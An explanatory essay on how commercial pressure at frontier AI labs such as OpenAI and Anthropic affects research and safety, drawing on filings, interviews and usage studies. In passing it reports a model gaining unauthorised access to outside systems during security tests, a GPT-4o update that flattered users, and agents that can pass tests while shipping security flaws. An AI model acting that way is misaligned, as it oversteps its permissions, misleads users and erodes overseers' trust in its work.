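# Are product focus and commercial success at AI labs compatible with research and safety?

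## How AI labs came to sell products

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The best-known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, and xAI (Grok). These companies are called labs partly because OpenAI and DeepMind began as places where researchers wrote papers. Those two now run some of the most widely used software in the world. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users as of September 2026. Several of these companies also warn that their technology could do great harm, and employ people to prevent it.

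Research staff at a frontier lab design and train the models. Product staff (engineers, designers, product managers) turn a trained model into an app, or into a service that other companies can build on. Safety work means research, testing and safeguards that aim to prevent harm to present users and harm from much more capable future systems. A single team rarely does all of it. Some safety staff research alignment, the problem of making a model pursue what its developers and users intend, within ethical limits. Others test models before release, and still others look for misuse of the live product.

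### From research lab to seller of ChatGPT

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. In 2019 its leaders added a for-profit arm with capped investor returns, because they did not expect donations to cover the computing power they wanted. In the summer of 2020 the company formed a product group to sell access to a language model called GPT-3. Evan Morikawa, who later managed about half of the engineers behind ChatGPT, told Gergely (2023), in *Inside OpenAI*, that the company had about 150 staff in October 2020, nearly all of them researchers, and that the product group was a handful of people. Three years later that group had grown to about 150 in a company of roughly 700.

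ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, after a small team had spent some months trying out product ideas, and within a year it had 100 million weekly users. Research and product remained separate departments, but OpenAI placed researchers inside the ChatGPT team. Morikawa explained that many product questions, such as how to make answers more accurate or concise, are research questions. The company also wanted to avoid a split in which researchers only ran experiments and product staff only wanted to make money. This is a manager's account of a team at the height of its success, so it is better evidence of what OpenAI intended than of how disagreements were resolved.

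In 2025 OpenAI reorganised again. The business became a public benefit corporation, which must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns, and the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) puts the Foundation's stake at 26% and Microsoft's at 27%, though the 2026 investment has probably diluted both. Only the Foundation appoints the board. Its interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026), so the non-profit that oversees the business also gains financially when the business does well.

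### Who owns the other labs

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. It too is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, describes an unusual division of votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose special share carries no right to profits, elects a majority of the board. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. It is unclear how much the trust could do in a real conflict. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

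The remaining three labs belong to larger companies. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its own AI research group in 2023. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, builds its models in-house. Both Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet, earn most of their money from advertising. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and made it part of the rocket company SpaceX in 2026. A lab like these has to persuade its parent company to fund it, instead of persuading outside investors every year. The parent's managers will usually want the models to improve the products they already sell.

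### Where the money comes from

Subscriptions are the most visible source of revenue. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI counted more than 50 million subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users, or about one in eighteen. The rest cost money to serve and pay nothing, which helps explain why OpenAI has begun to sell advertising in ChatGPT. Although the public sees OpenAI as a chatbot company, Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* that business customers' share of its revenue passed half in the third quarter of 2026.

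Anthropic leans much further toward business customers. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* describes a company that is not building an advertising network, and quotes an analyst who thinks Claude is not competitive with consumers. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 250 customers each brought in more than $10 million over the previous twelve months. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the top five supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that nearly half of all revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with Anthropic. Commercial pressure, meaning the influence of revenue, user growth, investors and rivals on a lab's decisions, therefore differs between a lab that relies on a few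 large customers and one that has to keep a billion people interested.

The table compares the two independent labs in the third quarter of 2026. The OpenAI figures come from press reports collected in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), and the Anthropic figures come from Anthropic's amended filing.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
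| Revenue | about $10bn | $16.96bn |
| Change from the second quarter | up almost 50% | up about 47% |
| Change from a year earlier | almost threefold | about twelvefold |
| Adjusted operating result | loss of $10.9bn | profit of about $2.5bn |

The revenue figures somewhat favor Anthropic because it counts the full value of sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. Anthropic's "adjusted" figure also excludes staff share awards and certain charitable charges. With those included, it made an operating loss of $567 million. Even so, the gap in profitability is large, as OpenAI spent about $2.09 for each dollar it took in. OpenAI's sales have since stalled, at least for now. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports annualized revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged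 in two months, with quarterly performance nearly 20% below the company's projections.

Investors cover the difference. In February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion in investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank (OpenAI, *Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). In November it reportedly raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). Anthropic went public that same month and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

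A lab would find it hard to do without such money, mainly because of timing. It pays to train a model before it can sell it, and by the time sales arrive it is already paying for the next one. Meanwhile, rivals push prices down. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. Computing power bought at short notice is also expensive (Anthropic bought $5 billion of it in the third quarter), so labs sign contracts that run for many years. Anthropic's commitments now total about $895 billion, roughly thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter pace.

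Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. A lab that stayed at its present size might well cover its costs with revenue from customers. But outside money pays for growth, and a lab that stops growing may not stay at the frontier for long. Once it has signed the contracts, it also needs the growth it promised.

### How a chatbot is trained, tested and released

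The lab first trains the model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous quantity of text. This gives the model a great deal of knowledge but doesn't teach it to behave like an assistant, so the lab then trains it on examples of good answers.

The next step is training on human feedback. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The lab uses many thousands of these choices to train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. The second model's output is a reward signal, a score used in training to mark which of a model's answers are better. In the usual method, if two answers have scores a and b, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The lab adjusts the scoring model until these predictions fit the raters' actual choices as closely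 as possible. The chatbot then writes new answers, the scoring model grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Labs commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the chatbot's starting point, because too much training on the score can produce bad answers that still score well.

Besides using raters, a lab can base rewards on users' thumbs-up clicks in its app, automatic checks on mathematics and computer code, or another model's grading of answers against written rules. The choice matters because a reward based on users' reactions makes a product goal part of the model's training.

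Once a lab has a candidate model, it can run an A/B test, which gives two versions of a product to different users and compares what they do. These tests often measure engagement, meaning how often and how long people use the product, for example by counting daily active users. Gergely reported that in 2023 the researchers on the ChatGPT team were running such tests themselves. An engagement test can show within days that people return more often to one version, but it can't show whether that version's answers were true.

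Before a release, staff and sometimes outsiders also test the model for dangerous abilities and look for ways around its safeguards. The lab publishes the results in a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, tests and risks. The lab sets the required results in its safety framework, the published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. One of its thresholds is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it might meet that definition imminently, which according to Rijo would bring extra safety rules into force. The labs write these frameworks themselves and can revise them.

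### Three kinds of competition

People who say that products crowd out research and safety may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Most plainly, products compete with research and safety work for resources. A lab can use a chip to answer customers' questions, train the next model or run a safety experiment, but not all at once, and the same is true of an engineer's time. But revenue from sales also pays for more chips and engineers, so safety research can get a smaller share of a lab's resources and still get more in total. Suppose a lab gives safety research 10% of 100 units of computing power, and some years later 4% of 1,000. The share has fallen by more than half, while the amount has quadrupled. Which number matters depends on whether the safety problem has grown along with the models.

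Products can also influence which questions researchers choose, even where money is plentiful. Morikawa's examples, more accurate and more concise answers, are respectable research, and accuracy is good for safety too. But customers don't ask for a better theory of how models form goals, or for a way to detect a model that hides what it is doing. If researchers sit with the product team and judge their work by how it does with users, they may never raise such questions.

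The last kind concerns release decisions. When a rival has just launched a model, someone must decide whether unfinished testing is a reason to wait. The resources a lab gives its safety researchers don't determine that decision, since it could give them every chip they asked for and still launch over their objections, or keep them short of chips for years and still hold back a model when necessary. It matters who has the authority to stop a release, and whether that person's pay or position depends on approving it.

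### Two kinds of safety

"Safety" covers two different problems. One is harm to current users, as when a chatbot gives bad medical advice, encourages someone in a crisis to hurt themselves, or leaks private information. The other is catastrophic risk, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or a future system escaping its developers' control.

The two kinds of harm differ largely in the feedback companies get. Harm to users leads to complaints, news stories and lawsuits, and the people harmed are often customers, so a company has ordinary business reasons to care. Companies have no past catastrophes of the second kind to learn from, and most of the victims would never have been customers. A lab may therefore handle one kind of harm well and the other badly. It might run a polite, well-supervised chatbot while taking large risks with its next model, or study catastrophic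 risk seriously and neglect lonely teenagers. Some events fall in between. Anthropic disclosed in its filing that a model had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The incident may have harmed few people, but it bears directly on whether developers can control what they build.

The second problem also appears in Anthropic's filing, which is written for investors. Nolan noted that the company warned of "existential risks to society", but Mowshowitz found that it mentioned such risks only briefly and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That is one critic's reading, and companies tend to write share prospectuses cautiously.

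### The dispute

Few people in this debate dispute that frontier labs need a great deal of money, or that most of them now get it by selling products. The disagreement is about how selling products affects the rest of a lab's work. Some hold that a lab making a consumer product has to start from what users need, and that research which ignores those needs will produce something nobody can use. Others defend sales mainly because the revenue pays for research and safety work that no donor would fund, and gives a careful lab a say in how the industry develops. A third group thinks that commercial pressure makes both research and safety secondary, whatever the people in charge intend. The main points in dispute are what users' approval measures, who gets the staff and computing power, who can delay a launch, and whether anybody will pay for safety.

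## The view that a consumer product must start from what users need

*How will OpenAI compete?*, published in February 2026 by the independent technology analyst Benedict Evans, opens with two quotations. In the first, Fidji Simo, the executive in charge of OpenAI's products, describes researchers working for months on long-term goals until one of them messages her about "something pretty cool" and asks how she will use it in the chatbot or in business products. In the second, Steve Jobs tells Apple's software developers in 1997 that "you've got to start with the customer experience and work backwards to the ...".

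Evans thinks that OpenAI works in the order Jobs warned against. At most software companies, the head of product studies customers, draws up a roadmap (a plan of what to build and when), and asks engineers to build it. At an AI lab, Evans argues, the head of product does not control the roadmap. Researchers find out what a new model can do, and the product staff's job is to "turn that into a button". He adds that Kevin Weil and Mike Krieger, the product chiefs of OpenAI and Anthropic, had made similar points the year before. OpenAI's reporting lines fit this description. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's Fidji Simo on ads in ChatGPT and ending the Code Red*, wrote that chief executive Sam Altman oversaw research and computing power, while everything else reported to Simo. She considered this a privilege.

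Evans sees the arrangement as a problem because research alone no longer gives a lab a lasting lead. About half a dozen organisations have models of similar quality, and they overtake each other every few weeks. Chatbots are also hard to differentiate, since they are little more than a box for typing and a box for answers. A lasting advantage would have to come from new uses for the model, and a lab whose product staff wait to hear from the researchers has no obvious plan for finding them.

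Evans's argument is about business strategy. He does not discuss safety or tell labs to give up long-term research. The view that research itself should begin with users' needs goes further than his argument.

### How lightly people use ChatGPT

Evans argues that something is missing because most people use ChatGPT rather little. Only about 5% of users paid for it, and 80% sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or fewer than three a day, according to figures from OpenAI's end-of-year promotion. Simo's explanation, quoted in The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative*, is that models can do far more than most people experience from day to day. Evans suspects that talk of such a gap is a way to avoid admitting that OpenAI has not yet found a product people clearly want. A more capable chatbot won't necessarily help someone who can't think of anything to ask it.

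The message counts are weaker evidence than he suggests. He infers that most people use ChatGPT a couple of times a week at most, but a person who sent 900 messages in a year could have opened it every day. Some users will also have joined partway through the year, and use was growing fast. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study by economists at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) counted 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier. Their July figures imply an average of three to four messages a day per weekly user, so a minority of heavy users probably sends a large share of the total.

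The share of paying users has risen since Evans wrote. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, reports more than 100 million subscribers among 1.2 billion weekly users, about one in twelve. This total includes business accounts, which the 5% figure left out. The Chinese outlet DoNews, in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, puts the number of paying business users in February at 9 million. Including them raises the February share to roughly 6.6%, so the increase to 8.3% is real but modest.

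People also seem to use ChatGPT more as they get used to it. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), after six months users send 50% more messages a day and have tried twice as many distinct tasks. That comparison probably excludes people who quit within the six months. Evans's description of usage as "a mile wide but an inch deep" now looks too harsh, though eleven in twelve users still don't pay.

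### The case for shipping first

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, gave nearly the opposite advice in an August 2025 interview on Lenny's Podcast (*Nick Turley*). The makers of ordinary software know what it will do before they release it, and are unsure only whether people will like it. Turley said the makers of a new language model don't fully know what it can do either, so they can't know which parts to polish. He advised releasing the model early, watching what people try to do with it, and improving that.

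His main example is ChatGPT. Selling its models to app developers had taught OpenAI little, because users' complaints reached it only through the developers, and every change to a model broke somebody's app. Around the time GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI held a hackathon, where staff could build whatever they liked. Their ideas included a bot to help run meetings and a coding tool. But whenever the team tested a specialised tool, people wanted to use it for something else.

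After a couple of months of this, the team of volunteers ran out of patience and decided to release an open-ended chatbot. One of them came from the supercomputing group and had once built an iPhone app. They launched ten days after the decision, without a way for users to see their past chats. Until the night before the launch, it was called "Chat with GPT-3.5". They planned to gather data over the holidays and then shut it down. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, also writes in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that the company released a research preview to see what would happen, and that no one predicted the scale of use. Executives enjoy telling stories like this about their own companies, but the awkward name suggests that nobody expected a hit.

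If Jobs's rule is about how inventions happen, ChatGPT is a counterexample. Nobody had asked for a general chatbot, and the prototypes the team abandoned were the ones designed for a specific need. But Turley also said that the GPT-3.5 model had been open to developers for at least six months before the launch, and that anyone could have built something like ChatGPT with it. OpenAI's main addition was the customer experience: a simple, free page to type in, with no waiting list. Without that page, the technology had found no comparable audience in half a year, as Evans would expect.

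Jobs's example of the rule is closer to Turley than the quotation suggests. In All About Steve Jobs' transcript *WWDC Closing Chat 13 May 1997* (1997), he recalls the LaserWriter, an early laser printer for offices. Apple had already put together the printing engine, controller and software when Jobs picked up the first printed page and realised that the company could sell the printer. It only had to hold up the page and ask people, "do you want this?" The engineers had plainly not waited for customers to request a laser printer. Jobs insisted that Apple be able to show an ordinary person the benefit without explaining the machinery.

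The origin of ChatGPT shows that discovery can precede design, but products still need design. Turley accepted this when he said that a company has no excuse for leaving its product unpolished once it knows what people are doing with it. He compared ChatGPT to MS-DOS, the system of typed commands that personal computers used before Windows, and said that OpenAI had not built its Windows yet. Turley and Evans still disagree about how long a lab can go on discovering uses. Turley expects to keep doing it because the models keep changing. Evans worries that rivals will copy whatever a lab learns, and that thousands of other companies are looking for the next big use at the same time.

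One spectacular success is also weak evidence of how often the method works. Evans lists an app platform, a browser and a social video app among OpenAI's launches in a year when it seemed to be trying to do everything at once. The company cut back its side projects during 2026. Turley conceded that "GPTs", customised versions of ChatGPT that anyone can build, had let consumers do little that they couldn't already do with the ordinary model. Businesses, however, used them a great deal.

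Turley's account also qualifies the claim about roadmaps. Product staff write "evals", tests that specify good behaviour for a particular use, and researchers use these to improve the model. He attributed about a third of the gains in retention (the share of users who come back) to making the model better at popular uses and more pleasant to talk to, another third to research-based features such as web search and memory, and the rest to ordinary product work, such as letting people use the product without an account. These are rough guesses by someone with a stake in the answer. Still, they suggest that product staff have considerable influence over how a lab refines an existing model. They have much less influence over what the next model will be able to do, since Turley says a research lab doesn't tell its people what to research.

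### What people do with chatbots

A lab that starts from users' needs has to find out what they are. Shortly after ChatGPT launched, Turley filled his weeks with fifteen-minute interviews. He normally stops interviewing when he can predict what the next person will say, but with ChatGPT he never reached that point. Before building a product team, he hired data scientists, who set up software to sort conversations by topic.

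Chatterji and colleagues used similar software for the largest published study of the subject. They took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025 and had a language model classify it, so no person read the messages. Nearly 80% of messages fell into three groups: practical guidance, looking for information, and writing. About a tenth of all messages were requests for tutoring or teaching. In two-thirds of the writing requests, users wanted ChatGPT to change text they had supplied instead of producing new text. Only 4.2% of all messages concerned programming. A co-author wrote on the blog forklightning that this was much less than expected, so even people close to the company had misjudged what its customers were doing.

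OpenAI has since extended the series. Rijo (2026) examined the new files, which cover a million classified messages a month, in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*.

| Share of consumer messages (Rijo) | July 2024 | September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
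| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Work-related, any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

In the earlier study, the number of work messages more than tripled between June 2024 and June 2025, from 213 million to 716 million a day, even though their share of all messages fell from 47% to 27%. A falling share therefore does not necessarily mean that people have lost interest in using ChatGPT for work. The newer figures also leave out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's separate tool for programmers, and many people who once pasted code into ChatGPT have presumably moved to Codex. Both datasets exclude minors and anyone who refused to let OpenAI train on their messages. People with something private to discuss may well be more likely to refuse.

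The source of the data also matters. In a widely read analysis of posts on Reddit and other sites, therapy and companionship were the leading use of generative AI. Chatterji and colleagues put relationships and personal reflection at only 1.9% of messages. They think the posts were unrepresentative, which is likely, because people are probably more inclined to post about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than one that fixed a cover letter. Even at 1.9%, these uses account for about 50 million of the 2.6 billion messages sent each day.

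### Needs, requests and metrics

Suppose a student asks ChatGPT to write an essay that is due tomorrow. The student may instead need to learn how to write one. OpenAI's records will include a message in the writing category, perhaps a click on the thumbs-up button, and probably another visit when the next essay is due. A lab guided by those records would keep improving the essays it wrote for a student who was learning less.

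Needs, requests and metrics often agree. The first thing users asked for after the launch was a record of their past chats, and they were surely right to want it. But users sometimes need things they haven't asked for. Turley said customers had not been begging for a voice feature. OpenAI built one because its researchers had worked out how to make a model handle speech. He had also thought of ChatGPT as a productivity tool until he noticed people asking it for marriage advice.

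Usage data record what people attempt, but are much weaker evidence of whether the product helped them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) sorts work requests into 165 activities, such as preparing teaching materials, but it counts a teacher who got a muddled worksheet the same as one who got an excellent one. Experiments in which people put a price on access come closer to measuring value. Chatterji and colleagues cite one estimate that generative AI was worth at least $97 billion to Americans in 2024, beyond what they paid for it. Such estimates still rely on users' own judgement of what helps them.

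Turley said that OpenAI looks at whether people return over several months, and doesn't care how long they spend in the app. That is a sensible choice for a tool meant to solve problems quickly. But people also return to things that are bad for them, and in 2025 OpenAI had to deal with an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users.

The user-first view is therefore harder to apply than it sounds. It is most convincing if "needs" means what would help people by their own considered standards. A lab can't learn that from daily user counts, so it has to study outcomes, consult experts (such as doctors for medical questions), and sometimes decline to give users what they ask for.

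### Research that has no customer yet

Jobs was willing to follow his rule at the expense of research. In the same 1997 session, a developer asked when Apple would deliver intelligent agents, programs that would do a user's work for them. Jobs answered that it would be foolish to bet the next five years on research when Apple could already see how to make networked computers far better, though a few people could keep working on agents in the background. The technology writer John Gruber (2014) recounts with approval that Jobs also dismantled the Advanced Technology Group, Apple's pure research department. Gruber notes that Nokia spent about nine times as much as Apple on research and development between 2004 and 2007, and argues that Apple's smaller budget reflected better focus.

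Agents are now among the main products AI labs sell. Jobs could still have been right about Apple, which was in trouble and probably could not have built a useful agent in five years, but other people had to work on the problem for decades without a customer. Gruber's own cautionary tale is NeXT, the company Jobs ran before returning to Apple, which built admirable software that never became a successful product. Apple bought NeXT, and that software became the foundation of nearly everything Apple sells. Putting customers first can be good advice for one company but still hurt the industry if every company follows it, because somebody has to do the research that others later turn into products.

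A frontier lab is more exposed to this problem than Apple was. OpenAI's researchers made GPT-3 before the company had a product group to sell it. If they had started from what customers were asking for in 2018, they would have had no particular reason to train ever larger models to predict the next word.

The user-first rule also leaves out research into whether a future model might hide its intentions, because customers don't ask for it. Everybody needs protection from such a model, but nobody notices that need while using the product, so a lab has to fund the work for some other reason and shield it from the product schedule.

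The separation that Evans criticises may be useful here. In December 2025 OpenAI declared a "Code Red", an emergency effort to speed up ChatGPT's growth as rivals caught up. Simo told Heath that it affected the ChatGPT and product research teams but not the long-term research groups. Heath's newsletter, Sources, had earlier reported that the safety teams also answered to Altman and not to her. If product staff had controlled the whole roadmap, they could have assigned everyone to the emergency effort. Simo's account is weak evidence that the separation held, and the separation protects research only as long as Altman wants it to.

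### Programmers and businesses

Evans treated Anthropic's lack of a consumer product as a weakness. Its models often led the benchmarks, but hardly any consumers had heard of them. Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI in revenue, so a lab evidently doesn't need a popular consumer chatbot to succeed commercially.

The broader rule holds up better, and is in some ways easier to follow when the customers are programmers and companies. A programmer can often tell within minutes whether code runs, and companies put their requirements in writing. Turley recalled that OpenAI built a business version of ChatGPT because companies had begun to ban the original over privacy, and that such customers insist on security and medical-privacy standards, which a more intelligent model does not help meet. Meeting those standards is traditional product management. Anthropic's users also have more in common with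 each other than ChatGPT's do. Chatterji and colleagues cite a study in which programming made up 33% of work-related conversations with Claude, although the gap with ChatGPT's 4.2% is partly due to the different samples.

Even so, business users surprise the labs too. OpenAI designed Codex for software development. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues), a study by OpenAI staff and paid academic contractors, found that Codex's active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and fastest among people who were not software developers. A lab that built only what programmers asked for would have missed these customers. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) likewise found people using AI for tasks outside their own occupation, some of which became a regular part of their work.

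Metrics are no more reliable with business customers than with consumers. Johnston and colleagues report that the median employee in a legal role at OpenAI generated 13 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025, but the company probably did not need 13 times as much legal text. It can also be unclear whose needs count when a lab sells to businesses. The manager who buys a coding agent is often not the programmer who uses it, and neither may ever meet the people who rely on the finished software. An agent can satisfy both the manager and the programmer with code that passes every test but contains a security flaw.

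## The view that commercial success pays for research and safety

On this view, a lab sells chatbots and coding agents to pay for research that customers don't ask for, such as studying whether a future model might hide its intentions.

Anthropic is the best-known defender of the argument. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote to guide Claude's behaviour. The company believes that AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history, and describes its decision to build it anyway as "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, it argues, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to less careful developers. The argument depends heavily on that condition, which each new lab helps bring about by making the race a little harder to stop.

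Relying on commercial success to support research and safety works only if sales give a lab something it could not get otherwise. Defenders of this approach cite computing power, access to the most capable models, influence over rivals and lawmakers, and knowledge of how models fail in real use.

### Revenue and computing power

OpenAI's leaders gave up on relying on donations in 2019, and the sums that labs have raised since then suggest they were right, because no philanthropist funds AI safety research on anything like that scale. Mowshowitz calculated from Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus that the company had raised about $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Its stock market debut in November and a private sale of shares brought in another $107 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

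Most of this money came from investors rather than customers, because investors expect revenue to keep growing. Parekh (2026) points out in *AI* that Anthropic's revenue now exceeds its spending on computing power, but the company has promised to buy far more computing power than its present sales could pay for. A lab that relies on sales to pay for safety is therefore relying partly on future sales.

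Investors also expect a return. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day the shares began trading to demand a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI by themselves. The money that pays for safety research thus also pays for using AI to build better AI, the work that many safety researchers fear most.

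Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that if Anthropic makes safety decisions that hurt its profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to press the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took the opposite view at the debut, saying that a stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". He has a point, since a company with $131 billion in hand can survive a delayed launch that would ruin a poorer one. But Anthropic also has to keep growing to honour its contracts. Amodei had been less confident in February, when he admitted that the company struggled to balance safety with commercial pressure, according to *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

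### Access to the most capable models

A safety researcher could save a great deal of money by studying small models. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company's early statement of its strategy, gives four reasons why that is not enough:

- Some of the most serious problems may arise only in models close to human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and a weak model can't do this well.
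- Researchers want to make future models safe, so they need to know how safety methods change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, compelling evidence of it will probably have to come from large models.

Anthropic adds that renting access is not enough either. An ordinary customer sends text to a model and gets text back. Interpretability research, which studies what a model is computing internally, requires access to the model itself, as do many retraining experiments.

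The company admitted in the same statement that safety-minded research could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out, but because of this worry it used the model for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to release Claude only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This is good evidence that a lab with this strategy will sometimes give up a commercial lead. But Anthropic had much less to lose at the time, because it had no product or customers.

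Anthropic did not keep to this restraint. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, relays the complaint that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models. The company later released Claude 3 Opus and successors that it described as advancing the frontier. It is hard to say whether Anthropic broke its word, since the complaint describes an impression rather than a promise, but its practice changed. In September 2026, the critic Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it warned about.

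The four reasons support having a model near the frontier, but none requires a lab to have the world's best model or to sell it. The need for money adds pressure to have the best model, because customers can switch to a better one within days, and a lab that loses them may not be able to afford its next model. Anyone who accepts the funding argument should therefore expect a lab to build more capable models than its safety research requires.

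Researchers may not have to work for a model's owner to study it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants outside evaluators to work inside labs with much the same access as employees. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept such evaluators whatever its rivals do. If the arrangement works, independent researchers will be able to study frontier models without selling anything. But someone still has to build the models, and for now the labs choose which evaluators to admit.

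### The "race to the top"

The most ambitious claim is that a successful lab can change how its rivals behave. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes a middle way between refusing to build AI and building it recklessly. Anthropic would show that a careful company can succeed commercially, and would "make safety something on which AI companies compete". He calls this a race to the top. A spokesperson used nearly the same words to Nolan in November 2026.

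If a lab publishes a rule that it will run certain tests before every release and then keeps growing, it shows that a company can afford the rule, which a university proposing the same rule could not do. Rivals then find it harder to claim that the rule would ruin them. Business customers and job applicants can ask those rivals why they have no such rule, and lawmakers have a working example to copy. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, its list of public safety goals, includes giving policymakers "a tangible path" for managing AI risks across the industry.

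Safety frameworks are the usual example. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. OpenAI, like Anthropic, takes credit for such developments. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* claims that OpenAI's framework helped inspire the commitments.

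The sequence fits the theory, but Dubach's *Two Anthropics* argues that shared pressure from regulators could also explain why the frameworks look alike. The British government asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before the summit it hosted in November 2023. The other labs probably copied Anthropic's model in response to government pressure, and it is hard to say how much would have happened without Anthropic.

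Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, complained that the 2023 statement didn't explain why other labs would take any notice of Anthropic's safety work. In at least one case, competitors influenced Anthropic instead. When it loosened its framework in February 2026, its chief science officer said that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

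A lab can also use its influence over lawmakers to get rules that suit it. Lansing notes that Anthropic opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and then endorsed the much weaker SB 53. This is a little unfair to Anthropic, which wrote to the governor after lawmakers amended SB 1047 that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. But Anthropic had asked for many of those amendments, so it did use some of its influence to soften the bill.

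Amodei no longer thinks the race to the top is enough. In September he wrote that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, and called for slower development. He later proposed legal limits as well. Karpf reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. The heads of two rival labs would hardly have responded this way to the head of a small research institute, so Anthropic's success got it a hearing. But the rivals gave up nothing by agreeing, and Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic doesn't intend to slow down alone.

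Anthropic has lost some allies who might have vouched for it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". He didn't say how many, and his own organisation sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. But Anthropic's strategy of leading by example works less well when other safety experts publicly reject its approach.

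### Learning from use

OpenAI puts more weight on what a lab learns by releasing its models. Its March 2025 statement defends iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps, learning from their use, and correcting faults as they appear.

OpenAI used to expect a sudden jump from AI that solves toy problems to AI that changes the world. If that were true, a lab would learn little about the first dangerous model from working with weak ones. OpenAI now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the one before. On this view, it writes, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because a lab can make the next system safer by studying how people use and misuse the current one, while society gets time to adapt.

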